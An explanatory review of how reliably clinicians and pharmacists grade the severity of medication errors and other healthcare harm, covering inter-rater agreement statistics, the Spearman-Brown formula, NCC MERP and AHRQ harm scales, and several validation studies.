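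Whether differences in judges' harshness count as measurement error depends on how the scores will be used. A researcher who only wants to rank medication errors, with the same judges scoring all of them, can ignore constant differences in harshness. The reliability of one judge is then 4 / (4 + 3), or 0.57. A hospital that wants to investigate every error scored above 7 has to include those differences, because a harsh judge will put more errors above 7. The reliability of one judge is then 4 / (4 + 1 + 3), or 0.50.

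Averaging scores over several judges leaves the variance from real differences between errors unchanged and divides the remaining variance by the number of judges. With three judges, the researcher's generalizability coefficient is 4 / (4 + 3/3), or 0.80, and the hospital's is 4 / (4 + 4/3), or 0.75. Researchers who use the 0-to-10 scale usually treat 0.8 as the minimum, and the hospital needs a fourth judge to reach it. One analyst could therefore recommend three judges and another four from the same scores.

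### How many judges the average needs

A shortcut called the Spearman-Brown formula gives the same results without the full breakdown. Let r be the reliability of one judge, v the variance between errors and e the error variance, so that r = v / (v + e). Averaging over k judges reduces e to e/k, so the reliability of the average is v / (v + e/k). Rewriting that in terms of r gives:

reliability of the mean of k judges = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

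The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. It can also be solved for r, the reliability of a single judge. If the average of three judges' scores has a reliability of exactly 0.8, then r = 0.8 / (3 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

| Judges averaged | If one judge has 0.50 | If one judge has 0.57 | If one judge has 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
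| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Dean and Barber concluded that four judges were needed. By the formula, four is the minimum only if the reliability of a single judge lies between 0.50 and 0.57. Real differences between the errors therefore made up a little over half of the relevant variation in scores from single experienced professionals. The rest came from differences between judges, professions and occasions, and from interactions among these.

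Taxis, Dean and Barber validated the scale for Germany in 2002. Franklin, Assunção-Costa and colleagues (2023) did the same in Brazil in *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*. They invited 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists to score 50 errors, again with 16 known outcomes and 10 cases scored twice. Three judges were enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, which puts the reliability of a single Brazilian judge between 0.57 and 0.67. The difference between needing three judges and needing four may be tiny, since a single-judge reliability of 0.58 requires three and 0.56 requires four.

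The Brazilian team also checked the repeated scores with a Bland-Altman analysis, which plots the difference between a judge's two scores against their average. For each profession, the points were spread evenly above and below the mean difference. This suggests that the changes between the two occasions were not lopsided, but they could still have been large. The spread would also be even if a judge scored half the cases 3 points higher the second time and the rest 3 points lower.

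Some later studies used five judges, based on a conference abstract. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* (Basil, Mohd Tahir and colleagues, 2024) reports a coefficient of 0.859 for a panel of five. The formula converts this to 0.55 for one judge, 0.79 for three and 0.83 for four, which is consistent with the original advice.

For comparison, if the Seattle radiotherapy raters' alpha of 0.376 is taken as the reliability of one rater, at least seven raters would be needed for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. The comparison is rough because the coefficients and cases differ. But it suggests that a department could get a usable score from raters who agree only fairly well, if it could have seven of them rate each report.

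Averaging scores for medication errors takes fairly little time. The judges in the Bath test took a mean of 49 minutes to score 50 errors on two different scales, so four judges would spend a little over three hours in total. Garfield and colleagues still counted the need for four reviewers as a possible drawback. For a hospital that grades every report as it comes in, the harder part may be finding four people who will each score it separately.

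A coefficient of 0.8 also leaves more uncertainty in individual scores than it might suggest. In the invented example, the average of three judges has an error variance of 1, so its standard deviation is 1 point. If their average is 5, a very large panel could easily score the same medication error anywhere from 3 to 7. Researchers usually call scores below 3 minor, 3 to 7 moderate and above 7 severe, so that range covers the entire moderate band. This uncertainty matters little in a study that compares hundreds of errors before and after a new computer system is introduced, but it does matter if the average is used to decide whether to investigate a particular error.

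### Errors that someone stopped

Researchers can use the scale to score errors that had no real outcome. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* used it for errors made in exercises without a real patient, with five experts scoring each error. Researchers can also use it for near-misses, but then they have to tell the judges how much of the error to assume reached the patient.

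In a study by Basil and colleagues, two pharmacists watched nurses prepare and give drugs in five Malaysian neonatal intensive care units. When they saw a dangerous error, such as an expired drug or a tenfold overdose, they stepped in, but the team kept the error in the data. Six experts (three neonatologists, a paediatrician, a clinical pharmacist and a senior nurse) then scored short descriptions of the errors from 0 to 10. The descriptions included details such as the baby's weight and diagnosis.

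The team told the experts to assume four things:

- the error reached the baby
- it happened once
- the baby's other medicines could be ignored unless the description mentioned them
- the ward followed its standard procedures unless the description said otherwise

The experts could ask questions and look things up, but they couldn't discuss their scores.

These assumptions would have removed much of the disagreement over the insulin order. Both graders would have had to imagine the patient receiving 50 units and assume that the midnight blood test took place. The assumption of a single event also settles how much of the error to imagine, which the AAPM's rule for radiotherapy leaves open. Nobody has compared scores with and without these assumptions, so their effect on agreement is unknown.

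Based on the experts' scores, 1,018 of the 1,288 errors (79%) were potentially moderate and 30 (2.3%) were potentially severe. These shares are hard to compare with those from other studies, even ones that use the same scale, because newborns in intensive care are more fragile than most patients. The Malaysian study also counted a score of 7 as severe, while the usual bands count it as moderate. And if one country's judges are harsher than another's, averaging over more of them won't remove the difference.

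### Asking for probabilities

A score of 5 can mean that moderate harm is nearly certain, or that the patient will probably be fine but might die. Five pharmacy students at the University of Bath and their supervisor tried to remove that ambiguity by having judges state how likely harm was. *Dataset for "Validity and reliability of a method"* (Al Atassi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which had a similar design to the original. Thirty doctors, nurses and pharmacists scored 50 errors, 15 of which had a known outcome, and scored 10 of them again two weeks later. The accompanying paper appeared online in December 2024 and in print in January 2025.

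The judges scored each error from 0 to 10 and then divided 100% among five levels of harm, taken from a risk matrix of the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), a former British health body. The survey form includes two worked examples:

| Error | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing paracetamol one week out of date | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
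| Failing to respond to very high levels of gentamicin, an antibiotic | 0% | 25% | 50% | 24.5% | 0.5% |

The researchers converted the percentages into a risk score from 0 to 10. A simple method would be to assign the five levels 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points and average the points, weighted by probability. With this method, the paracetamol error would score 0.03 and the gentamicin error 5.01.

A linear fit to the old scores accounted for 99% of the variation in the new ones (R squared = 0.99). Both scales needed at least three judges to reach 0.8. The judges found the two scales about equally easy to use, and 59% preferred the new one.

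Part of that match comes from the design, because the same judges used both scales, one directly after the other on the same page. A judge who has just given an error a 6 is likely to choose percentages that fit a 6. Giving the two scales to separate groups would have been a fairer test. The figure was also almost certainly calculated from scores averaged over the judges, since individuals' scores would be unlikely to match that closely.

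Even so, the result suggests a reason for the judges' disagreement. If they had differed mainly in how they combined likelihood with severity, with one scoring the worst credible outcome and another the most credible one, asking for the chance of each severity level should have brought them closer together. But the number of judges needed didn't fall. More likely, judges already weigh these chances when they choose a number from 0 to 10, but disagree about what the chances are. For example, one might think a double dose of lithium will hurt one patient in 50, while another thinks one in five, and a form with five boxes gives neither of them new information about lithium. A modest gain in reliability is still possible, because any single-judge reliability from 0.57 to 0.67 gives the same minimum of three judges.

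The wording of the five levels may also have made judges less consistent on the new scale. The NPSA's definitions combine the degree of injury with other criteria that can point to a different level. For example, one error in the survey, giving a patient one vitamin B tablet instead of two, is negligible if judged by injury. But it also fits the minor level, which includes "wrong drug or dosage administered, with no adverse effects". The moderate level includes a wrong dose with potential adverse effects, although the percentages are already meant to express potential effects. Two judges who expect the same outcomes for the patient could therefore fill in the boxes differently.

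The Bath percentages cover only the chance of harm once the error has happened, not the chance that someone will catch it or that it will happen again. The VA's matrix and Mayo Clinic Arizona's three-digit score separate severity from recurrence, but the Bath result is not evidence for or against doing so.

Percentages are useful even if they don't improve agreement. Two judges who both score an error 5 may expect quite different outcomes, and two who score it 3 and 7 can't tell from the scores why they differ. If they compared percentages, they could see, for example, that they disagree only about the risk of death, and look up that risk.

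### The same errors under NCC MERP categories

Many hospitals use categories instead of a numerical scale. The best-known set comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) in the United States. Its index has nine categories, from A, for circumstances that could lead to an error, to I, for an error that resulted in death. The council designed the index to classify actual harm, but researchers often reword it to cover potential harm.

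Fahmy, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of two methods of assessing the potential clinical importance*, applied a reworded set of categories and the 0-to-10 scale to the same 155 errors, found in a survey of 2,008 intravenous infusions at 16 English hospital sites. At each site two observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, agreed on a category for each error. Later, two other nurses and two other pharmacists, who had not seen the assigned categories, scored written descriptions of the errors from 0 to 10.

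The two methods produced similar totals. The observers put 137 errors (88%) in category C (reached the patient but unlikely to cause harm), 17 in D (likely to need extra monitoring) and one in E (likely to cause temporary harm). On the 0-to-10 scale, 138 errors (89%) were minor, 17 were moderate and none were severe. These totals alone don't show whether the methods agreed on individual errors.

The observers and judges mostly picked out different errors. Of the 18 errors that the observers rated above category C, only six or seven were moderate by the judges' scores (the published figures differ by one). The observers put the other 10 or 11 moderate errors in category C. If category C counts as minor, the two methods agree on about 86% of errors, but kappa is only about 0.3. The example of 100 near-miss reports shows much the same pattern.

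Fahmy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.36 between the ranks of the errors under the two methods, which they call weak. Because 88% of the errors were tied in one category, even perfect agreement about which errors were worse would have produced a correlation of only about 0.55. The low figure therefore partly reflects these ties and understates how well the two methods agree.

The scores on the 0-to-10 scale ran only from 0 to 4.75, with a mean of 1.7, and that narrow range would also have lowered the judges' reliability. Dean and Barber's figure of four judges comes from a set of cases that included serious harm. If the real differences between errors in the invented example had a variance of 1 instead of 4, the reliability of one judge would fall from 0.57 to 0.25. The average of four judges would reach only 0.57, and it would take 12 judges to reach 0.8. For a batch of mostly trivial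 errors, averaging three or four judges, as advised, is therefore likely to be less reliable than the validation studies suggest.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the scales from the effect of who used them. The observers had been on the ward and knew the patients' circumstances, while the judges had only a description. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of an unusual dose that is right for one patient and harmful to another. They chose to use each method as hospitals and researchers normally do, which makes the result realistic but hard to explain.

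Raters may also have been told to imagine different things. Fahmy and colleagues describe the reworded categories as based on the most likely outcome if nobody had intercepted the error. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the protocol for the infusion survey, describes them as based on the likelihood that the error would have caused harm. These two rules can lead to different grades. For example, if an infusion error has a one in ten chance of causing a cardiac arrest, its most likely outcome is no harm, but few nurses would be comfortable calling it harmless.

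### What known outcomes can test

Judges can agree and still be wrong, so the validation studies also compared the scores with what had happened to real patients. Dean and Barber found a clear relationship between the scores and the known outcomes. In the Bath test, the mean scores for the different outcome groups did not overlap on either scale. Franklin and colleagues report that the Brazilian judges' scores largely matched the outcomes of the 16 cases. Garfield and colleagues found 40 tools for rating the severity of prescribing errors, of which only five had been tested for validity. Only the 0-to-10 scale and one adaptation of the NCC MERP index had acceptable evidence of both reliability and validity.

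Most of this evidence comes from people connected with the method. Bryony Dean Franklin (then publishing as Dean) developed it with Barber, and she also worked on the German and Brazilian validations, the 2018 comparison and the review. The review lists her role as a possible source of bias. The Bath team had no such connection and got similar results.

In the tests, the average scores distinguished errors that did serious damage from errors that did little, which would be unlikely if the judges were guessing. But this is a fairly easy test, because the known outcomes range widely and a pharmacist doesn't need fine judgement to see that some overdoses are worse than a missed tablet. The averages also come from up to 30 judges. If one judge's scores have a reliability of 0.57, the mean of 30 judges' scores has a reliability of 0.98, so groups that are clearly separate in the study could still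 overlap when a panel of three scores the same cases.

The test also wouldn't detect scores that are consistently too high or too low. If every judge halved every score, the outcome groups would keep the same order and relative spacing, but the cut-offs at 3 and 7 would put many errors in the wrong band. Studies that report the share of "moderate" errors depend on those cut-offs, and the known cases provide little support for them.

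A deeper problem is that one patient's outcome doesn't show how well a judge assessed what could have happened. Suppose an overdose kills one patient in 20, and the test case describes the one who died. A judge who scores it 9 matches the outcome, while a judge who knows the drug well and scores it 3 appears to be wrong. If the case had described one of the other 19 patients, their marks would be reversed. With 15 or 16 such cases, luck could easily affect the results.

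Following many similar errors and counting how often they cause harm would be more informative. *Developing a process to measure actual harm from medication error* comes closest to this, though with a five-point scale. Researchers at a children's hospital reviewed 26,369 medication orders and watched staff give 5,137 doses. They rated the potential harm of every error they found, and expert panels then looked into what had happened to the patients affected by the higher-rated errors. The panels found eight cases of serious harm and none in the most severe category. The ratings of potential harm often differed from those of actual harm.

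Whether a long run of unharmed patients counts against the ratings depends on which outcome the raters had in mind. If they rated the worst credible outcome, such a run is no surprise. If they meant to rate the most likely outcome, it suggests that they rated too high. A score from 0 to 10 with no rule for assigning it is hard to prove wrong, because it can be defended as a rating of either outcome.

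Percentages would be easier to check than scores from 0 to 10. A judge who gives the gentamicin error a 0.5% chance of catastrophe is predicting about one death or irreversible injury in 200 such errors. But to distinguish that rate from one in 400, researchers would need to follow thousands of similar errors to the end without stopping any of them.

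## Intercepted drug errors graded by specialists, panels and trained pharmacists

Researchers have also measured how well individual raters agree when they sort drug errors into severity categories, without averaging their ratings. The kappas range from near zero to 1.0, although all the raters were health professionals and several of the scales are versions of the NCC MERP index. The kappa of 1.0 came from three pharmacists who had practised together on the same records, so they may have learned to give the same grades without learning to grade accurately.

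### Chemotherapy prescriptions judged by pairs of physicians

Ranchon, Salles and colleagues (2011), in *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, followed every chemotherapy prescription at a French teaching hospital for a year. Of 6,607 prescriptions, 341 contained at least one error, and staff intercepted 329 before the patient received the drug. Pharmacists judged that 191 of the intercepted prescriptions would have had no impact. Two physicians in the relevant specialty independently graded each of the other 138.

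The physicians had the prescription chart, a description of the error and the patient's history. On a worksheet, they chose one of seven severity levels, from no harm to death. The worksheet also had questions about which injuries they expected, such as kidney failure or nerve damage, and how many extra days in hospital.

| Specialty | Prescriptions | Kappa | Same level from both physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
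| Haematology | 53 | 0.75 | 43 (81%) |
| Oncology | 48 | 0.51 | 30 (63%) |
| Pneumology (lung medicine) | 37 | 0.42 | 21 (57%) |

Ranchon and colleagues do not report the figures in the last column. They are calculated from the kappas and from how often each physician used each level, assuming the kappas are unweighted. Across the three specialties, the two physicians chose the same level for 94 of the 138 prescriptions (68%).

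Each specialty seems to have supplied only one pair of raters, so the lower agreement between lung physicians than between haematologists may reflect the individual raters more than their specialties. Experience with chemotherapy could still explain the difference in kappas, as Ranchon and colleagues think it explains why the haematology and oncology wards made fewer errors.

Neither lung physician was consistently harsher than the other. One put 30 of the 37 prescriptions in the two levels that involve no harm, and the other put 21 there, but only the more lenient physician called any of the errors fatal. If a hospital had raised all of this physician's grades to correct for leniency, the disagreement over those errors would have grown.

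### How firm the count of averted deaths is

Ranchon and colleagues report that the interceptions prevented between four and eight deaths. The two haematology physicians each graded three errors as fatal. The two oncology physicians graded one and three errors as fatal, and the two lung physicians graded none and two. The lower counts from each specialty add up to four, and the higher counts add up to eight.

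In each specialty, the number of errors that both physicians rated fatal can't exceed the lower of their two counts. So at most four errors were rated fatal by both physicians, and at least eight by one or both. These are limits on two different counts, not a margin of error. The number rated fatal by both could be below four, because two physicians who each counted three fatal errors may have chosen different ones.

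The list of errors behind the count suggests that this happened. It contains eight overdoses and one dose of vincristine that staff were about to inject into the spinal canal instead of a vein. The two physicians used the "death" level 12 times in all. If the nine errors were on separate prescriptions and each received that grade at least once, both physicians chose "death" for three of them and only one did for each of the other six. Specific agreement on death would then be 2 × 3 / 12, or 50%. Seven of the eight overdoses were at least ten times the intended dose, so the physicians would then have disagreed about some errors that look like the easiest to grade.

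Some of those disagreements were large. The lung physician who called no errors fatal judged that one error would have required life-sustaining treatment and graded the rest as temporary harm or less. The other physician called two errors fatal, so the first must have graded at least one of those two three or more levels lower.

The count also depends on what the physicians assumed would happen after each error. One prescription was for 592.5 mg of vinblastine instead of 9.48 mg, more than 60 times the right dose. To reach the patient, it would have had to pass the pharmacist who analysed the prescription, the double checks during preparation, the final pharmacy check and the nurse. Ranchon and colleagues call the evaluations "arbitrary" because they ignored what staff would have done if they had discovered the error immediately. In effect, the physicians counted the deaths that would have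 occurred if every error had reached the patient and staff had not responded. This is a reasonable way to grade how dangerous an error is, but it probably overstates how many patients would have died if one check had failed. The vincristine error is the exception, because it had already reached the ward when staff stopped it.

Raters who grade errors differently can still produce similar cost estimates. The two haematology physicians' grades led to estimated costs of €42,943 and €42,952. The first physician's grades implied about €7,900 for new hospital admissions and the second's about €5,400, but an opposite difference in the cost of longer stays offset this. The lung physicians' differences did not offset each other, and their totals were €16,191 and €9,240.

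### A panel and the original classifiers of potassium errors

Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, compared grades from two groups of raters. They selected 47 typical errors from 440 reports about potassium from Finnish intensive care units, dated 2007 to 2017. Head nurses, as local classifiers, had already graded the harm. In 2022, seven experts in intensive care or medication safety graded the same errors in an online survey.

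The panel reached consensus on 42 of the 47 errors (89%), but its median grade matched the original classifiers' grade on only 25 (53%), with a kappa of 0.34. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that the experts agreed with each other and the nurses were out of step.

Kurttila and colleagues calculated consensus from the survey answers, without discussion of the grades. They merged the experts' eight-point scale into four groups (unknown, no harm, minor to moderate harm, and severe harm) and required at least 70% of the experts, or five of the seven, to choose the same group. Five of the 42 errors fell short, with only four experts in agreement, but still counted as consensus because the middle half of the grades spanned no more than one point. Under this rule, the experts can reach consensus even if four decide that a patient was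 unharmed and three that the patient suffered minor harm.

If five of the seven experts choose one group and two choose another, only 11 of the 21 possible pairs of experts agree, or 52%, which is about the same as the panel's match with the classifiers. The experts probably agreed more than this on many errors, since five was only the minimum. But Kurttila and colleagues give no kappa among the seven, so it is hard to tell how much more they agreed with each other than with the nurses.

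In Kurttila and colleagues' list of 47 cases, the panel graded 13 errors higher than the classifiers had, 6 lower and 25 the same. For the other 3, the classifiers had recorded the harm as unknown. The paper also says that the panel graded most of the errors higher, but the list shows this only for most of the errors on which the panel and the classifiers disagreed.

The classifiers had graded eight of those 13 errors as harmless, so the panel could not have graded them lower. The researchers had also looked for errors where the classifier recorded no harm but the person who wrote the report described consequences, and in these cases the classifier is likely to have missed something. Of the 26 errors that the classifiers had graded as harmful, the panel graded five higher and six lower. These results are weak support for the conclusion that potassium errors may be more serious than reported.

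Agreement varied widely by type of error. The counts below come from the list of cases, and the kappas are the published ones.

| Type of error | Errors | Same grade | Panel higher | Panel lower | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine omitted | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Wrong rate | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Wrong medicine | 11 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Wrong dose | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Wrong route | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 |
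| Contraindicated | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong concentration | 13 | 3 | 7 | 3 | −0.12 |

Most of these groups are too small for kappa to mean much. The panel gave all three wrong-route errors the same grade, and did the same with the three contraindicated combinations. When one side never varies its grade, kappa is zero however often the two sides match. The errors in concentration are more informative because there are 13 of them and the disagreements follow a pattern. The panel graded seven of them higher, all involving solutions that were too strong, and three lower, all involving solutions that were too weak.

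The grades officially concern actual harm, since the researchers selected errors that had affected patients and the classifiers had recorded the consequences. But the experts were working from reports years later, and used a scale that covered whether an error "may have contributed" to harm. They consistently raised their grades for strong solutions and lowered them for weak ones, so they seem to have graded partly on potential harm, by how dangerous that kind of error is. The nurses were closer to the event and may have graded what happened. If so, some of the disagreement arose because the two groups were judging different things, and the kappa of 0.34 is poor evidence of how well either group grades near-misses.

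### Consensus and independent agreement

Researchers use several versions of consensus to arrive at one grade when raters differ. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists from other hospitals independently graded errors in intravenous feeding as if each had reached the patient. The researchers recorded a consensus when all three chose the same NCC MERP category and a majority decision when two did. They excluded errors with three different grades from the main analysis and discussed them individually.

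Keeping those outcomes separate is good practice because it shows readers how often the experts were unanimous. But leaving out the errors that received three different grades removes the hardest cases from the results, and a hospital still has to make a decision about those near-misses.

Other teams discuss their grades until they agree. In *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit*, a physician and a pharmacist reviewed suspected events separately, then settled every disagreement by discussion. Discussion may well improve the grades, because the pharmacist may know of an interaction that the physician has overlooked, but it may also just favor whoever argues more confidently. Grades settled this way are not evidence of reliability unless a second pair, working separately, reaches the same ones.

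### Pharmacists trained on shared records

In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) needed to grade errors consistently for a trial at an Australian children's hospital that was replacing paper drug charts with electronic prescribing. Three clinical pharmacists from outside the hospital reviewed 35,260 medication orders and graded the potential severity of each error on a five-level version of the NCC MERP index, from no or minimal harm to death.

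The pharmacists first worked from written definitions and detailed guidelines. They graded the same sets of patient records separately, then met to discuss every difference. After the training, the researchers tested the pharmacists' agreement, using the most experienced of the three as the gold standard. The lowest kappa was 0.77 for the type of error and 0.76 for severity. The pharmacists started to collect data on their own only after this test. In a second test a year later, the lowest kappa was 0.95 for type and 1.0 for severity.

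If the test errors had roughly the same mix of grades as the errors in the trial, an unweighted kappa of 0.76 means the pharmacists gave the same grade about 84% of the time. The lung physicians agreed far less, though both groups had to guess at harm that might have happened. Training raters to a shared standard can evidently bring their grades close together.

A kappa of 1.0 means that the grades in the test matched completely, but how strong this evidence is depends on the number of errors in the test, which the article does not give. Two pharmacists who would agree on 90% of errors in the long run would still agree on every error in a test of 20 about one time in eight. The earlier figure of 0.76 also served as an entry requirement. The test was meant to ensure good agreement before the real work began, so a poor result would presumably have led to more training and another test.

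The kappas show only how closely the others' grades had come to match the most experienced pharmacist's. The grades may have converged because all three understood the guidelines better after a year, or because they had picked up shared habits that the guidelines don't describe. Having a new pharmacist grade errors using the same guidelines, but without attending the meetings, could help separate these explanations. If the new pharmacist's grades matched theirs, another hospital could expect to reproduce the method from the guidelines alone.

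Consistent grading mattered more to the trial than correct grading. Errors graded 3 or higher, which the researchers counted as potential adverse drug events, rose by 62% in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing. If the pharmacists graded too harshly, they presumably did so for both paper and electronic orders, and the comparison would still hold.

That assumption is harder to defend for new kinds of error. The electronic system made duplicate orders more common because doctors correcting an order sometimes typed a new one and forgot to cancel the old one. The rate of duplicate therapy rose by 82% in the first 70 days. If the pharmacists tended to overrate duplicates, part of the rise in dangerous errors came from their grading. Staff also reported mistakes in selecting from drop-down menus, which paper charts don't have. An overall kappa doesn't show how well the pharmacists agreed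 about errors like these, and trainees get little practice with them from old records.

A separate panel checked what had happened to patients, but this could test the pharmacists' grades only loosely. The panel reviewed 172 patients with errors graded 3 or higher and found evidence of harm in 21. It didn't review errors with lower grades, so it could not have found any that the pharmacists had underrated. The panels also generally assumed that there was no harm if none was recorded, although staff had rarely noticed the errors and so had little reason to look for ill effects.

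### Agreement within a group and between groups

Even trained reviewers can disagree about which events could have caused harm. Kunac, Reith and colleagues (2006), in *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, had three health professionals independently review suspected events among children in hospital. Kappa was 0.73 for whether a drug had harmed the child, but only 0.20 for whether an event was a potential adverse drug event, with a confidence interval reaching zero. Agreement was therefore close to chance on whether an event had the potential for harm, a judgment that comes before rating how severe the harm could have been.

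The reviewers graded seriousness on seven levels, for actual and potential events together, with kappas from 0.06 to 0.34. Merging the seven levels into serious and not serious raised kappa to 0.50. Kunac and colleagues conclude that trained reviewers can assess seriousness reliably, which seems too favourable a reading of these kappas. The result is hard to compare directly with the Australian pharmacists' 0.76, because the scales and events differ and the pharmacists had to show good agreement before they started.

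A shared professional background can affect grades much as shared training does. Bourne, Shulman and colleagues (2016), in the conference abstracts *ESICM LIVES 2016*, sent 50 prescribing errors from critical care to ten doctors, ten pharmacists and ten nurses at five British sites. Each graded the clinical impact on five levels, from none to life-threatening. On average, doctors graded 0.25 of a level lower than pharmacists and 0.53 lower than nurses. If a nurse always gave either the same grade as a doctor or one level higher, a gap of 0.53 would mean they disagreed on about half the errors.

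Within professions, the intraclass correlations were 0.887 for pharmacists, 0.829 for doctors and 0.739 for nurses. Bourne and colleagues call this "intra-rater" reliability, but it compares different people in the same profession. They do not state whether the figures describe one rater or the average of ten. If they describe the average, the formula used earlier for averaged medication scores converts them to about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22 for a single rater. The differences between professions remain in either case. If a hospital replaced a pharmacist with a nurse as its grader, its near-misses could be rated as more severe even if nothing had changed on the wards.

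A small team can also agree with its own past decisions even when agreement between raters is low, so a hospital that checks only the team's self-agreement could miss the problem. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, an expert team reviewed the records of 25 patients and repeated the review a year later. Kappa between the team's two reviews was 0.74 for whether an adverse drug event had occurred, while the inter-rater kappa for the same question was 0.24. These figures concern actual harm, and they are imprecise because there were so few patients.

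Whether agreement between groups matters depends on what the grades are for. A hospital that wants to know whether its near-misses are becoming less dangerous can use one trained team, as long as the team and how it grades stay the same. A national body that compares hospitals, or a hospital whose trained graders leave, needs grades that outsiders would also give. Researchers often don't collect evidence on whether outsiders would agree. *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team*, a systematic review of pharmacists' work in acute and emergency departments, found that the included studies rated the severity of medication errors in widely different ways, and that only two had an independent group of staff rate it.

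## Hospital harm scales and whether potential harm is harder to grade than actual harm

Agreement on the severity of intercepted errors is probably low because raters have to imagine the outcome. But raters might also disagree about harm that has already happened, for example because they draw the line between mild and moderate harm in different places. If so, a better rule about what to imagine would only partly improve agreement. Studies in which staff graded actual harm can show whether such disagreement occurs.

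### The AHRQ Harm Scale

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Common Formats, standard definitions that let hospitals pool their reports of safety events. The Harm Scale in version 1.2 has five levels, from no harm to death. Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, gave nine clinicians one training session on the scale and had them all rate the same 400 cases, 50 for each of eight kinds of event, including falls, infections and medication errors.

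Kappa was 0.51, using the version that treats every level as equally likely by chance. If that figure covers only the five severity levels, two trained clinicians gave the same level only about 61% of the time, even though they were grading harm that had occurred.

The clinicians agreed most when the patient had died and least when the harm was mild. Death is easy to recognise afterwards, but the French physicians' disagreements over fatal chemotherapy errors suggest that it is hard to predict. The level that is easiest to grade for actual harm is therefore hard to grade for potential harm.

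Agreement also varied by kind of event, from fair for medication errors and blood transfusions to good for infections. A rater can look up an infection's diagnosis and course of treatment, while a wrong dose may leave few traces.

Most of the variation in the clinicians' grades came from real differences between cases, and much less came from some raters being stricter than others. Anatchkova and colleagues project a reliability of 0.85 with more than two raters. If that means three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.65 for a single rater. In a later analysis by largely the same team, *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017) found that two pharmacists were as reliable as three physicians, at 0.83, which works out at 0.71 for one pharmacist and 0.62 for one physician. They also estimate that a single rater would misclassify about 5% of reviews for severe harm.

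In the British and Brazilian tests of the 0-to-10 scale, a single judge's ratings of potential harm had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.67. Ratings of actual harm were only slightly more reliable, and a wider spread of severity among the AHRQ cases could explain the difference.

Anatchkova and colleagues conclude that the raters' profession and experience made little difference. Their evidence is thin, because they had only nine raters across three professions and three levels of experience, or about one per combination. A much larger test suggests that experience does help. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys of hospital managers responsible for quality, risk and safety. The first, in 2011, went to 921 managers at 89 organisations and tested version 1.1 of the scale. The second, a year later, went to 13,280 managers at 102 organisations and tested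 version 1.2. Kappa was 0.51 for the old version and 0.47 for the new one, or 0.58 among the more experienced raters.

With either version, fewer than 60% of the managers agreed on a single score in three of the nine scenarios. In those scenarios, two managers picked at random would give the same score at most 52% of the time. Under version 1.1, the managers had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm". Version 1.2 replaced those levels, and the managers then had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm. These disagreements come from the boundaries between levels, so they would also affect near-misses, even if two raters imagined the same outcome.

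Nurses at an American cancer centre also graded inconsistently when Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) had them grade ten scenarios with two versions of the scale, as reported in *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*.

### Korean nurses and the mislabelled specimen

Agreement was lower still in a South Korean study, with a kappa of 0.21. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, gave nine scenarios to 287 nurses at two hospitals. The nurses chose from seven categories based on the NCC MERP index. The highest was "sentinel event", which the survey defined as an error that may have contributed to or resulted in the patient's death.

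Lee and colleagues, who gave the nurses no training for the survey, attribute the low figure partly to a lack of education in grading harm. However, nearly all the nurses had received some patient safety training, and 63% said it had covered the grades and criteria for reporting incidents. A lecture on the categories is evidently less effective than grading the same records and discussing every difference, as the Australian pharmacists did.

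The published counts are enough to calculate how often two randomly chosen nurses would have picked the same category, and how often only one of them would have called the event serious, meaning severe harm or a sentinel event.

| Scenario | Same category | Disagree on whether it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the wrong site | 57% | 7% |
| Laceration during surgery | 39% | 41% |
| Allergy to contrast dye | 38% | 49% |
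| Abdominal infection | 37% | 27% |
| Medication overdose | 35% | 19% |
| Mislabelled specimen | 33% | 49% |
| Medication by the wrong route | 30% | 17% |
| Chest tube drainage | 30% | 7% |
| Medication at the wrong time | 28% | 5% |

The mislabelled specimen comes closest to a near-miss, because a wrong label does no harm by itself and a grader has to imagine a patient being treated based on someone else's result. Of the 287 nurses, 110 rated the mislabelling as moderate harm, 66 as severe harm and 103 as a sentinel event. Lee and colleagues mention it as a case where the degree of harm was unclear.

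Yet the nurses matched on the specimen almost as often as on the average scenario (36%). They were just as divided over whether the contrast allergy was serious, although staff can observe an allergic reaction. Nearly all the nurses agreed that the harm in the chest tube scenario was not serious, even though Lee and colleagues describe that scenario as unclear too. Having to imagine the harm therefore can't be the main reason for a kappa of 0.21.

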